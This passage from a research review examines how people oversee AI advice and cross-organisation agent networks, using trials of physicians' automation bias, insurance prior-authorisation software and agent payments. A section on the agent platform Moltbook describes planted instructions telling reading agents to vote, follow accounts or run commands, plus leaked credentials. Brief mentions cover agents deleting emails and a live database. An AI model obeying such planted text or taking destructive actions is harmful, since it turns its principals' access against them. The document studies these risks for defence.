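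Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, although Tsuchiya and Baba call it over-reliance. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be correct, a participant is right 64% of the time, each of three advisers is right 70% of the time, and all four make independent errors. A unanimous panel that contradicts the participant is then right 88% of the time. If the advisers are copies of one another, it is right only 57% of the time. The participants couldn't tell whether their advisers were closer to being independent or to being copies.

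With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less likely to go along with the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks, but had no significant effect on the income task. On the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, 38% when one dissented and 21% when they split three to two. The dating task showed a similar pattern.

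It is less clear that dissent helped people tell good advice from bad. One dissenter among five advisers did not significantly increase how often participants kept a right answer on any task. On the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 37% when one dissented, because they also ignored majorities that were right. After a three-to-two split, participants were no more accurate than before they read the advice, and on two of the three tasks they were less confident.

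The setting also differs from a recommendation network. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that classify a case by checking its features one after another, and a language model only put their reasons into words. The advisers did not receive one another's results, so none could drop another's caveat. Nothing suggested to participants that the advisers belonged to different organisations with different interests. Participants also saw every adviser's prediction, whereas the coordinator sees one line of advice.

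An earlier set of experiments suggests that it matters who decides when to bring in another adviser. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 participants, in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI recommendation, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This was true whether the second opinion was presented as coming from another person or another AI model. Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that second opinions often contradicted correct AI recommendations.

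In their third experiment, some participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. These participants chose to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the result gives some support to letting the coordinator call the ward when she has doubts, instead of attaching a second opinion to every discharge.

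### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even though they know far more about their task than crowdworkers do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which researchers randomly assigned physicians to two groups in the summer of 2025. Both groups could consult suggestions from ChatGPT on six cases. One group's suggestions were error-free, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The trial was small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while a copy of the registry entry, DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44.

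All the physicians had trained in how language models work and how to evaluate their output, and they were free to ignore the suggestions. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, those who received faulty suggestions averaged 73.3%, and those who received error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%. The newsletter also reports a reduction of 14 percentage points, which is larger than the 11.6-point gap between these averages and may be statistically adjusted.

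Both groups had AI, so the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and can't show how the physicians would have done with none. AI-Rx still describes the loss as an effect of exposure to AI. If all the harm fell on the three faulty cases, physicians lost about 23 points on each of them, which is a large effect in people who had just learned what to look for.

No hospital would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. If the advice were wrong in one case in twenty and physicians reacted to each error in the same way, their average score would fall by only about one point. But people may check less carefully when errors are that rare, and a trial in which half the advice is wrong can't measure this.

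*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists in which the AI had a more realistic error rate. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings of lung tissue (2.3%). The pathologists were less accurate after AI assistance in 32 readings (0.6%). Twelve of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. Such harm may have been rare partly because pathologists, unlike the coordinator, can look at the same evidence as the model.

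Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether showing doctors the sources behind AI advice protects them from false reliance on it. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each question, they read an AI answer with its citations, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 of their wrong answers and giving up 23 right ones. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

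The citations gave physicians useful evidence about whether the AI was right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found at least one source that supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they found no source that supported the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if they found one.

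The numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may have judged the sources more generously. Even so, the result is a warning to designers of provenance displays. If the coordinator sees "bed report based on staffing forecast" on her screen, she may find the advice more credible, even though the forecast includes a note that nobody has confirmed the night shift. A list of sources should therefore also show any conditions attached to them.

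Explanations do not reliably stop people from following wrong recommendations either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations of the AI's predictions. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), wrong suggestions influenced physicians working on endocrinology cases, who also sometimes failed to take up correct ones.

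According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but that physicians working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. This result may understate what reviewers can add, because in experiments based on written cases, the AI can usually read everything the physician can. Such experiments leave out one of the best reasons for having a reviewer, which is that the reviewer may have information the AI lacks. The coordinator, for example, can ask the ward nurse.

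### Automated review before the physician

Some designers want AI agents to check one another's work before a person sees it. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system with up to three levels of review, modelled on how hospital staff refer difficult cases upwards. Agents in roles such as pharmacist or cardiologist each state how risky a case is, how confident they are and whether the case should go to the next level. Another agent combines their opinions, and the system can request human review.

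The system reportedly beat the alternatives on four of five sets of medical safety tasks. Removing the first level of review reduced performance the most. Using the strongest models at the first level and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere. For a hospital, this suggests spending money on the first check instead of saving the best model for the last one.

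They also ran a small study with six doctors and 20 triage cases. The doctors decided each case themselves, then saw the system's recommendation and a flowchart of how its agents had reached it. The system was right in 8 cases on its own and in 12 with the doctors' feedback, which corrected four wrong answers without making any right ones wrong.

That is encouraging but could easily be luck. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, four changes would all go in the same direction in one out of eight studies. A larger study would also need to check whether the system improves when it tries again without feedback. The doctors' decisions were right only 51.8% of the time on average, which suggests that the "correct" answers were debatable.

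The doctors also disagreed about the system, although they all saw the same flowcharts. Kim, Jeong and colleagues measured the reliability of the doctors' average ratings on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values around 0 mean none. It was 0.61 for whether human review had been necessary, 0.26 for whether the recommendation was appropriate, and −0.10 for whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat one reviewer's impression that an agent network is safe as a measurement of its safety.

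The system mostly requested human review when its agents rated the stakes as high, and often when they were very confident. This is a reasonable way to use scarce doctors, but it depends on the agents recognising high-risk cases. If the regional score makes a frail patient look healthy, every level may make the same mistake, rate the transfer as low-risk and not request review. One team also ran all the agents here, and the hospital couldn't insert a reviewer between the clinic's agent and the supplier's.

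### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

These experiments take the reviewer's abilities as given. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that working with agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. She argued that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about the situation when it fails and they have to take over.

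They think agents make this worse in several ways. Agents do work that would have kept the user's skills fresh, and newcomers may never learn those skills. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop reading what they approve. Agents also produce more text than anyone can follow, so users look for shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

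They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the next version may produce more such output, which is even harder to review properly.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The claim about attention has the most support, since it rests on decades of automation research and is consistent with trained physicians in Pakistan accepting planted errors. The study of programmers is direct evidence about agents, though some of the shortcuts may be sensible, because a programmer with a hundred changes to review can't read every line and tests catch many mistakes.

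Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research on several kinds of automation as evidence for the loss of skill, but some of the newer evidence is indirect. It includes programmers' accounts of how dull and distant their work has become, and a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show whether someone could spot a bad recommendation a year later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the feedback loop as a risk and do not measure it.

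Short experiments can't settle whether people lose skill by using AI. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants worked for about 50 minutes, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered 16 questions. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with similar people who never used it during that time.

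Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This is a good reason to expect the task to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't learn it.

In the discharge case, some skills seem more at risk than others. A coordinator who still visits the ward will still get practice at judging a patient's condition. But if the agents always choose where the patient goes, she may get worse at comparing a clinic with home nursing, and a coordinator who has only ever worked with the agents may not think to compare them.

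### Helping the reviewer judge the advice

People who record their own answer first should find it easier to notice that they disagree with the advice. The studies by Tsuchiya and Baba, by Chanda and colleagues, and by Kim, Jeong and colleagues required this of every participant, so they can't show how much it helped. They do show that it isn't enough, since participants still abandoned right answers when a panel unanimously disagreed with them or when wrong advice was well cited. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and participants did better with either than with conventional resources.

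Lu and colleagues note that forcing people to think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance but make them reject more good advice. In a network, the reviewer can also judge only part of the question before seeing the recommendation. The coordinator can read the ward notes and write "not fit before Friday", but she can't form an independent opinion of what the insurer's policy covers.

Warnings shown alongside AI advice improved physicians' scores in a randomised trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. Others also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language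 models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to spot than natural ones. When someone alters one model's recommendation, there is no particular reason for the other models to make the same mistake. If all the models underestimated the risk for the same kind of patient, the light would be green and the physician might trust the advice even more. A test with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

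Designers could also show disagreement between agents instead of presenting only one recommendation. When Lu and colleagues varied how often the second opinion disagreed with the AI, more disagreement reduced people's reliance on both right and wrong advice. Their results and those of Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that showing disagreement makes people more cautious but not reliably more accurate. Showing what the agents disagreed about might help more. For example, "The insurer would cover home nursing, but the hospital's agent preferred the clinic" gives the coordinator something to check, unlike "two agents out of three agree."

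None of these experiments told people that their advisers shared a source, so it is unclear how reviewers would use that information. A coordinator who reads the warning "risk and cover both use the regional score" might sensibly count the two results as one. She might also ignore the warning because it appears on nearly every case, or distrust good advice because the wording sounds alarming.

### Changing the conditions of review

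Reviewers also need enough time and attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long or risky work over several people. They also recommend that reviewers assess related actions together and leave routine checks to software. These proposals draw on research about fatigue and automation, but none of the experiments above varied how many recommendations a person had to review in an hour. A hospital can calculate how many reviewers it needs to keep up with its discharges, but it can't use that calculation to predict how many errors each reviewer will miss after the thirtieth case. Researchers could test this by giving similar coordinators 5, 10 or 20 cases an hour and comparing how many errors they miss.

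A hospital can save time by reserving thorough reviews for risky cases, which is roughly how Tiered Agentic Oversight works. The system did better when its agents worked at several automated levels than when they all worked at one. That result is about the agents' answers and doesn't show that the doctors saw the cases where they could help most. The six doctors agreed only moderately on which cases needed a doctor. To find out what it was missing, a hospital would also have to send reviewers some cases that seem low-risk.

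Planted errors, which airports already use to test screeners, are the most direct way to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers used them in both trials with physicians who had AI training, but only as a one-off test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting errors during normal work and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results to judge employees. People may also learn to recognise the planted cases instead of checking every case properly.

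Such measurements take a long time to become precise. If a hospital planted one unsafe transfer a week and a coordinator caught 14 of the first 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The hospital could judge the screen and the workload sooner by pooling the results of all its coordinators, but it would still have little basis for ranking individuals.

The hospital should also plant two kinds of error and report the results for each separately. One is an error that a careful coordinator should find by reading, such as a plan to move a patient whose ward notes plainly say that she can't be moved. The other is an error such as a missing night nurse, which the coordinator will find only by ringing the clinic. If nearly everyone misses the second kind, more training in careful reading won't help, and the hospital should put the unconfirmed shift on the screen or require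 a call.

None of the experiments above included a waiting period between approval and action, which would give people time to correct a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose a different kind of delay, in which users choose whether and when to see the advice.

In the discharge case, two days already pass between the coordinator's approval on Tuesday and the transfer on Thursday, but they are useful only if somebody learns something in that time. The clinic could confirm the night shift on Wednesday, and the approval could lapse if no confirmation arrived. That would probably be better than a fixed delay of a few hours with no check. The hospital would have to keep the patient's bed until the wait was over, so waiting periods make most sense for steps that are hard to reverse.

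Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop a recommendation. Participants in these experiments could overrule an adviser by choosing a different answer, without having to explain themselves to a manager or keep another patient waiting in the emergency department. The experiment with the crashed drone measured how responsible people felt, not how many errors they caught.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from the jobs of people who benefit when the advice is approved. The coordinator's double role violates the second recommendation. An experiment could measure how much this matters by giving some participants a reason to avoid rejecting advice, such as having to find another bed for the next patient. If they accepted more planted errors than the other participants, the authority to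 refuse would be weaker in practice than it appears in the hospital's rules.

### What no experiment has yet tested

No participant in these experiments judged advice from a real recommendation network, in which agents of several organisations build on one another's results. The advisers either worked separately or belonged to one system. The experiments therefore can't show how often reviewers would notice that a condition had been lost in a handoff between agents, or that an option had dropped off the list before they saw it. They also can't show whether people trust an insurer's agent less when they know that the insurer saves money on lighter care.

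Researchers also haven't compared the three places where people can oversee a network. A hospital with a limited budget might want to know whether it would prevent more unsafe transfers by testing agents jointly before it admits them, by showing coordinators a short provenance record, or by giving coordinators twice as long for each case. The studies above mostly test changes at the moment of review, so they offer no basis for that choice.

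A fairly easy first experiment would use invented patients and planted faults, as in the proposed test of provenance records, but vary what coordinators see. One group would see only the advice, such as "transfer on Thursday". A second would also see the shared source and the unmet condition. A third would see only the advice but could phone an actor playing the ward nurse or the clinic. If 40% of coordinators caught a fault with the advice alone and 60% caught it with the extra information, researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to include many sound recommendations, because a coordinator who refused every transfer would catch every fault but leave the hospital full.

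## Evidence from deployed agent networks, incidents and interviews

Some organisations already use agents in their dealings with one another. As of late 2026, though, many of these arrangements have an agent on only one side, and many of the published figures come from companies that sell the agents.

### What is in use

Reid and colleagues collected examples from procurement, freight, banking and payments. Another comes from US health insurance, where SuperDial's agents phone insurers on behalf of hospitals and doctors' practices. The company announced in November 2026 that its agents had completed more than ten million calls.

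| Use | Who runs an agent | Who is on the other side | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries to US health insurers | SuperDial, for hospitals and practices | Insurers' staff or automated phone systems | In use |
| Electronic approval of treatments in the US | Hospitals and insurers can each connect their own software | Each other | 29 organisations testing the data exchange |
| Negotiations with suppliers | Pactum, for Walmart | People at the suppliers | In use |
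| Freight rates and bookings | HappyRobot, for DHL, Ryder, Flexport and others | Mostly people at the carriers | In use |
| Card purchases | Customers, through Mastercard's Agent Pay | Shops and banks | In use in Australia |
| Fraud detection | 13 banks, in a trial by the payment-messaging network Swift | Each other | Trial in 2025 |

None of these clearly matches the discharge case, where several organisations' agents build on one another's results before a person decides. The banks in Swift's trial shared patterns of fraud instead of customer data, and Reid and colleagues cite the trial as a sign that organisations want to cooperate in this way, not as a working network of agents. Retailers' pricing systems react to one another many times a day, but by reading competitors' prices and not by receiving results from one another, so there is no handoff to trace.

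Reid and colleagues consulted businesses, so their findings don't cover emergency services or armed forces. Those organisations may be ahead of businesses or behind them, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish what they use.

### Health insurance approvals

In the United States, health insurers often have to approve a treatment before they will pay for it, a step known as prior authorisation. The hospital or practice sends a request with the medical details, and the insurer's software either approves it at once or passes it to a clinician. Cohere Health (2026), which supplies such software, reports that it helps insurers approve 85% of requests in real time, and that a physician reviews the rest. Its clients are 17 health plans covering 25 million people, according to *How Clinical Intelligence Eliminates Health Plan Friction*, an LA Times Studios interview with the company's chief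 product officer.

Large insurers such as UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna say that AI doesn't deny care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that this is technically true, but points out that the software determines which requests a clinician sees and what state those requests are in. Sutter works for a company that handles billing for hospitals, so she isn't neutral, but her point follows from the insurers' own description of the process.

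The insurer's physician therefore oversees only part of what the software recommends. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are for care that the patient doesn't need. The software approves 85 requests and sends 15 to the physician, including 4 of those 5. The physician finds a real problem in about one case in four, which is a good reason to stay alert. The fifth request is among the 85 automatic approvals, so nobody reviews it. Even if the insurer checked 100 randomly chosen automatic approvals, it would have a 31% chance of finding no error. According to Sutter, experts used to review random samples like this, and now they review the cases the software selects.

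The opposite error, in which the software treats necessary care as doubtful, is more dangerous for patients. LA Times Studios cites a 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* that documents a rise in AI-assisted denials, concentrated in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. Lawsuits and congressional investigations followed. The review and the insurers could both be right, because a physician may sign every denial and still refuse more care than before if the software keeps presenting requests as suspect.

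Hospitals can't see how the insurer's software sorts their requests. Insurers often treat the criteria as proprietary, and Sutter adds that the criteria can change without the hospital's knowledge. A hospital can put more clinical detail into each request to try to get an automatic approval, but it can't know in advance whether this will work. The provenance record doesn't cover what happens inside the insurer's system, and the coordinator's record would have the same gap if the insurer's agent sent her only "lighter care approved".

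When a hospital phones an insurer about a claim or a patient's benefits, both sides of the call are sometimes automated. SuperDial reports that its agents need about four minutes per call attempt when an insurer's automated system answers, and at least seventeen when a person does. These averages cover only requests where the agents got the information they needed, and insurers may have automated the simplest enquiries. Some of the automated systems may be plain menus rather than agents. SuperDial describes direct exchange between agents as a long-term ambition.

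A standard electronic channel is closer. US insurers have until 1 January 2027 to adopt new technology for prior authorisation, and *Prior authorization in the real world* (Hughes, 2026) discussed the industry's progress in late October. By then, 29 healthcare organisations had signed up to try the data exchange early, according to TechTarget's *Prior authorization automation hinges on human connection*. The chief information officer of Ochsner Health, one of the 29, found that hospitals and insurers often misunderstood each other's goals, and that resolving this was harder than setting up the technology.

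Hospitals and insurers are testing a connection together before they have to rely on it, which is a useful precedent for joint testing of agents. But they are testing whether data arrives in a standard form, which may not show whether "approved" has the same meaning in the software at each end.

### Purchases by agents

Card payments are the other reasonably well-documented case. Mastercard's Agent Pay is open to holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards in Australia. Visa and the payment company Stripe launched similar services at around the same time. The customer is the principal and sets the agent's authority. Because the shop and both banks can recognise an agent's purchase, they share a record of who paid whom and on whose behalf.

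That record covers the payment but not the advice that led to it. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds an unreviewed product-comparison tool in a public directory, and the tool skews its comparisons. The customer would get the wrong product even though every bank's record would be in order. If the customer authorised the purchase in advance, no person would have examined the choice. The customer could often reverse the mistake by returning the product, which isn't possible when a frail patient has spent a night in a clinic without a nurse.

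### What a high approval rate can show

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers approve recommendations, because the software logs every click, but the approval rate shows little about whether they catch errors. Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with the risk tool VioGén is one such rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 and a reviewer who rejects 50 at random both approve 95%, but the second stops, on average, only two or three of the wrong recommendations and rejects 47 or 48 good ones.

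The rate also depends on what counts as a decision. If an insurer's software approves 85 requests out of 100 and a physician approves 10 of the other 15, the insurer could truthfully report an approval rate of 95%. The rate for decisions made by a person is 67%.

Overrides and interruptions are just as ambiguous. Doctors who dismiss most of a system's warnings may be careless, or most of the warnings may be false. A programmer who rarely interrupts a coding agent may have stopped watching it or learned to give it clear instructions.

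These figures are more useful when combined with other data. If a hospital knows from following up patients that the network's advice is wrong 5% of the time, a coordinator who has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row has let through about 50 errors. If coordinators approve 90% of transfers on quiet days and 99% on busy days, and the patients are similar, the workload is probably affecting their judgement. If they approve planted errors as often as ordinary recommendations, they aren't telling the two apart.

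At a London conference in September 2026, reported by Mondaq, Sagar Shah of McKinsey predicted that for the next 6 to 12 months a person would still approve consequential actions, or take part in the decision, in most live uses. He expected more of the repeatable work to move to looser supervision within two to three years. Rob Price, whose company sells software for multi-agent workflows, warned that people skip alerts and approve outputs without properly reviewing them. He also thought that companies pay too little attention to other organisations' agents. These are informed opinions from people who sell agents or advise on them, and neither offered data on how reviewers behave.

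### Planted instructions on Moltbook

In the discharge case, all the principals except the supplier know each other. Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a social platform where agents post and people are supposed only to watch. Nobody vouches for its thousands of participants. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the platform's first 72 hours.

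They found attempts to plant instructions for other agents in 506 posts, or 2.6%. One post included a request for any agent reading it to vote for the post and follow a certain account, along with the commands for doing so. At that rate, an agent that read 100 posts chosen at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing at least one attempt to plant instructions.

A few accounts were responsible for much of the manipulation. One published 60 of the posts, nearly all of them identical, and another wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for agents to run. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from the researchers' own institute, Simula, Riegler explains that someone had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave this way. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of what people do when they can reach many agents at once than of what agents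 do when left alone.

Riegler and Gautam counted manipulation attempts but didn't measure how many agents obeyed, although their report's abstract calls the techniques effective. Their data included nearly half of the posts that the platform reported at the time, but only about 1% of the comments, where many of the agents' reactions would appear.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, came closer to measuring the effect. They used nine days of data from the same archive, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, and searched for attacks by matching patterns in the text. Of the responses to attacks, 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were warnings or reports, and 17% treated the attack as an interesting philosophical topic. These figures don't show how many attacks succeeded, because an agent can agree in writing and then do nothing, or carry out the instruction without replying.

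Posts containing attacks had an average score six times that of other posts. A platform that ranks posts by score would therefore show attacks to more agents, although some of the votes may be fake. Zhang, Mei and colleagues also found that 13.7% of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts. One operation published the same message 2,411 times under 136 names.

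*Form Without Function* (2026), another analysis of Moltbook, detected passwords, login tokens and keys to cloud services in posts, though a search of this kind can also pick up expired or invented ones. Anyone with a working key could act as the agent it belongs to. If the clinic's agent leaked its key, someone could send the hospital a false bed report that seemed to come from a properly admitted agent.

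Even if a hospital rightly keeps its risk agent off Moltbook, the supplier's agent might well consult public web pages to forecast staffing, and someone could plant instructions in those pages. If the agent followed them, the clinic would receive an altered forecast and the coordinator would receive an altered recommendation, but neither could inspect any system that the planted text had passed through.

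### Why each organisation may see only a small anomaly

Suppose 20 hospitals in a region each transfer 50 patients a month to rehabilitation clinics, and two of the 50 normally have to come back within a week. The clinics all use the same supplier's staffing forecasts. The supplier updates its agent, and the next month three patients come back to each hospital. A hospital would see three or more returns by chance in about one month in three, so no hospital has much reason to investigate. Across the region, however, returns have risen from 40 to 60, which would happen by chance in well under 1% of months.

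An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they belong to, a problem Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. They cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software, which predates today's agents. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no channel for agreeing on prices. An owner could not tell from their own improved results that competition had weakened, because that required comparing stations.

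Reid and colleagues suggest shared incident reporting and monitoring of the whole network as remedies. Under shared incident reporting, the regional agreement would require the clinic to tell the other participants when it discovers that its agent has been dropping conditions from bed reports, even if no patient was harmed. The hospital could then search its open recommendations for the same fault. The clinic's report would need to identify the agent's version and the affected messages for the others to know where to look.

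Monitoring the whole network can work even if nobody has recognised an incident. Each participant would send a common body a few counts, such as the number of transfers, returns and model updates, and that body would look for changes too large to be chance. In the example, the jump from 40 to 60 would be visible without any patient's file leaving a hospital. In markets, Reid and colleagues would let such monitoring trigger an automatic pause, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

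The regional health authority would be the obvious organisation to do the monitoring. Someone independent should also be able to check the figures, because the authority's own risk score could cause a rise in failed transfers.

Both remedies exist only in part so far. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports from every sector, but only after a harm becomes public. Riegler and Gautam's Moltbook Observatory monitors a whole network of agents from outside. It collects public posts but has no access to the agents' private instructions and no power to stop anything. For networks that connect organisations, Reid and colleagues presented both remedies in August 2026 as controls to build, and gave no example of either in operation.

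Public databases also give a distorted picture of what goes wrong. They include dramatic failures, such as the agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director and the coding agent that deleted a company's live database. A lost condition that delays one hospital transfer by a day doesn't make the news, and the hospital may never learn that an agent caused the delay. Companies that find a failure internally may not report it, to protect their reputation. The databases also don't count the agents that ran without incident, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A doubling in reports could mean that agents had become less safe or that twice as many were in use.

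### What clinicians expect

Doctors and nurses would notice some of the failures that never reach a database. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard explanation of agentic AI. The researchers then coded the transcripts and developed five themes from them:

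- AI moves from assisting with decisions to organising work.
- Automation redistributes work instead of removing it.
- Professionals delegate actions but keep the responsibility.
- Working conditions could get better or worse.
- Meaningful human control depends on how the organisation is run.

Participants often suggested discharge management as a task for agents. They were generally more comfortable delegating administration than anything involving clinical risk or judgement, but the two are hard to separate in discharge management. Reserving a bed for Thursday is an administrative task that also largely determines when the patient leaves the ward.

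Participants expected agents to save them time on paperwork, but they also expected to spend some of that time checking the agents. One physician thought checking everything would be "a different kind of work". A nurse worried about being unable to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the system would still be running and might need someone to step in. If the participants are right, a hospital that counts only the time saved on paperwork will overestimate the benefit.

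They also assumed they would take the blame. One physician said that "in the end it's still me who is responsible", even if the system had made the decision. Nurses stressed they would have to spot the mistake and deal with the patient. Mache and colleagues argue that professionals can't reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. The coordinator can't do any of these things with the supplier's forecast.

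Several participants wanted clear limits on what a system may do alone. They also wanted to know why it had acted and how they could object. One nurse predicted that without training and involvement, staff would either reject the technology or trust it blindly. Mache and colleagues conclude that organisations should specify which tasks agents may do, which actions need a person's confirmation and what counts as an exception. A hospital could write such rules for its own agents fairly quickly, but the insurer would have to agree before the rules applied to the coverage agent.

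These are mostly expectations, since few clinicians had worked with such agents. The participants were volunteers, so people especially interested in AI may have been overrepresented. The explanation at the start described AI that coordinates actions, which may have prompted participants to talk about coordination, although they drew the contrast with ordinary decision support themselves. None of the eight topics in the interview guide dealt specifically with agents that other organisations run. The study is therefore a good guide to what clinicians would want from a hospital that introduces agents, but it can't show how often they would catch a bad transfer.

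### What organisations report

Organisations have reasons to give a flattering account, because suppliers want to sell their agents and companies that use them want to appear in control. The organisations that told Reid and colleagues they seldom connect their agents on purpose were probably being accurate, since a company eager to impress would be more likely to exaggerate its networks than to play them down. But a company could honestly report too few connections if it doesn't know there is an agent at the other end of some of them.

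Shared reporting would also need organisations to cooperate, and a 2026 survey of US healthcare by Zelis suggests that many don't. According to TechTarget's article on Ochsner Health, fewer than half of the insurers and providers said they collaborate on cost and quality data, even though both analyse the same claims. Prior authorisation delays were a top source of friction for 37% of insurers and 42% of providers.

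Zelis sells payment services to both groups and has an interest in finding friction between them. The survey was also about relations between organisations, not about agents. Still, the two sides gave similar answers even though each had a motive to blame the other, which makes the result more believable. A hospital and an insurer that don't yet compare their figures on the same claims would have to start doing so before they could spot a fault that their agents share.
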